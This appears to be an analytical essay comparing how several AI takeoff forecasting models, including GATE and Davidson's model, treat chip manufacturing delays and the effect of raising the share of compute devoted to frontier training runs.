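In *GATE*, the planner can freely change the share of computation that goes to training every year. By default, the largest run at the start of 2025 has used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and AI systems have about 10²⁸ operations a year available. If the planner gives training 1% of those, the largest run grows to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations within a year. If the planner gives training 10%, the run grows to 1.05 × 10²⁷. That is seven times as large, not ten, because *GATE* treats training as continuous and adds new computation to what the largest run has already used.

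This choice leaves less computing power for running AI models. In a review of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt points out that it doesn't discuss how much computing power goes to research experiments compared with training and inference. A forecasting model that ignores experiments leaves out the software progress a developer loses when it takes chips away from them.

Epoch AI's essay on lead times also criticises *GATE*. It says the model's conclusion that the world should immediately invest $25 trillion in AI is dubious, and that *GATE* doesn't explicitly represent steps that have to happen one after another.

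### Could AI shorten the delays?

All these delays reflect how people currently build chips and factories. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI would shorten them. Quick improvements would come first and make AI more capable, which could then speed up the slower steps, for example by inventing faster ways to build chip factories. Davidson and colleagues also think that some of the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes only a little to progress in chips.

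They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. Chip delays play a different role in each.

In the gradual scenario, AI's improvements to software and chip technology aren't enough to make progress accelerate; AI and robots must also build more factories. Because of the delays, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and only later becomes extremely fast.

In the bumpy scenario, software progress is rapid at first but slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. Much of the further progress then has to come from chips, which also contribute slowly at first. How long this slow period lasts depends partly on the chip delay.

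In the rapid scenario, software improvements raise effective compute at least a millionfold within months. By the time those gains begin to run out, AI has already shortened the delays in making chips and building factories, so progress does not noticeably slow.

The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. A tenfold rise in the share of chips used for training would therefore provide a one-time gain equal to about a year of recent progress. That gain is minor in the rapid scenario but could cover much of the slow period in the bumpy one. A larger share of new chips would also shorten the time needed to accumulate enough for a training run, but not the year or so between tape-out and volume shipments.

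How much time AI could cut from that year depends on which parts of it are physically necessary. If the design worked the first time, the company skipped the test samples and the wafers never waited in queues, chips would arrive after a little over three months: about three weeks to make the masks, four to make the wafers and seven for testing, dicing and packaging. Going much faster would require new manufacturing methods.

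Davidson and colleagues think much shorter times are conceivable. They point out that fruit flies can double in number within days, so biology can reproduce a kind of computing hardware, the fly's brain, that quickly. They concede that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run many kinds of software, and that more flexible hardware might take longer to make. The comparison is little evidence of how soon anyone could replace lithography with something faster.

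Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more pessimistic about AI's effect on hardware, because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits. They expect computing hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years, mostly through better design. That estimate concerns how good chips can become, not how quickly factories can make them. They are less pessimistic about construction, and assume that a world close to transformative AI would build factories and power plants far faster than today.

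A larger share of output would cut the lead time by a greater percentage if the delay before volume shipments were shorter. With a 12-month delay and a nine-month doubling time, ten times the share of output cuts the lead time from 21 months to 13, or by 37%. If AI reduced the delay to three months, the same increase in share would cut the lead time from 12 months to about four, or by 65%.

### Where the models disagree

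The table lists each model's treatment of chip delays and the effect of a tenfold rise in the training share. Some of the effects are calculated from the models' assumptions because not every source discusses such a rise.

| Source | Chip delay | Can the training share change? | Effect of a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | One year for better hardware, then gradual build-up | Yes, about twofold a year up to a cap of about 10% | Takes about three years and shortens the simplified takeoff by about 2.5 years |
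| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Depends on the number of wafers needed | No step in the forecast covers it | Little benefit, because most chips have to run models |
| Epoch AI, essay | About one more year for each tenfold increase in computing power | Yes, within a developer | A one-time saving of about 1.5 to 3 years of growth |
| *GATE* | None, but fast growth is expensive | Yes, freely every year | A run about seven times as large within a year, in the example above |
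| Davidson and colleagues | Many months, which AI could shorten | Yes, but they give no number | About one year of recent progress, and a shorter wait for new chips |

The models differ most on how quickly frontier training runs' share of chip production can rise. The rise takes about three years in Davidson's model and happens within a single year in *GATE*. *GATE* assumes that one planner controls every chip, so no one has to outbid or persuade anyone else. Davidson's model has no such planner, but it doesn't include companies' incentives either, and he describes his assumptions about how investment changes as "hacky".

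Which model is closer to reality depends on whether the developer already has enough chips for the run. A developer can reassign its own chips almost immediately, as in *GATE*. But OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the world's working chips at the end of 2025. If its largest run used 2% of the world total, a tenfold rise would require 20%, more than the company had. The rest would have to come from purchases or other companies, which makes a rise over several years more realistic.

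The models also differ on whether spending more can shorten the wait. In *GATE*, a planner who pays enough can always get chips sooner. In Epoch AI's essay, a developer that needs a new factory has to wait for it, though the essay accepts that a large enough effort could shorten the wait. TSMC's refusal to give Nvidia all the capacity it wanted supports the essay, since Nvidia could easily have afforded a higher price. Yet expanding chip production has cost much less than *GATE* predicts. *GATE* therefore seems to overestimate what money can buy within a few months and underestimate how much production the industry can add over a year.
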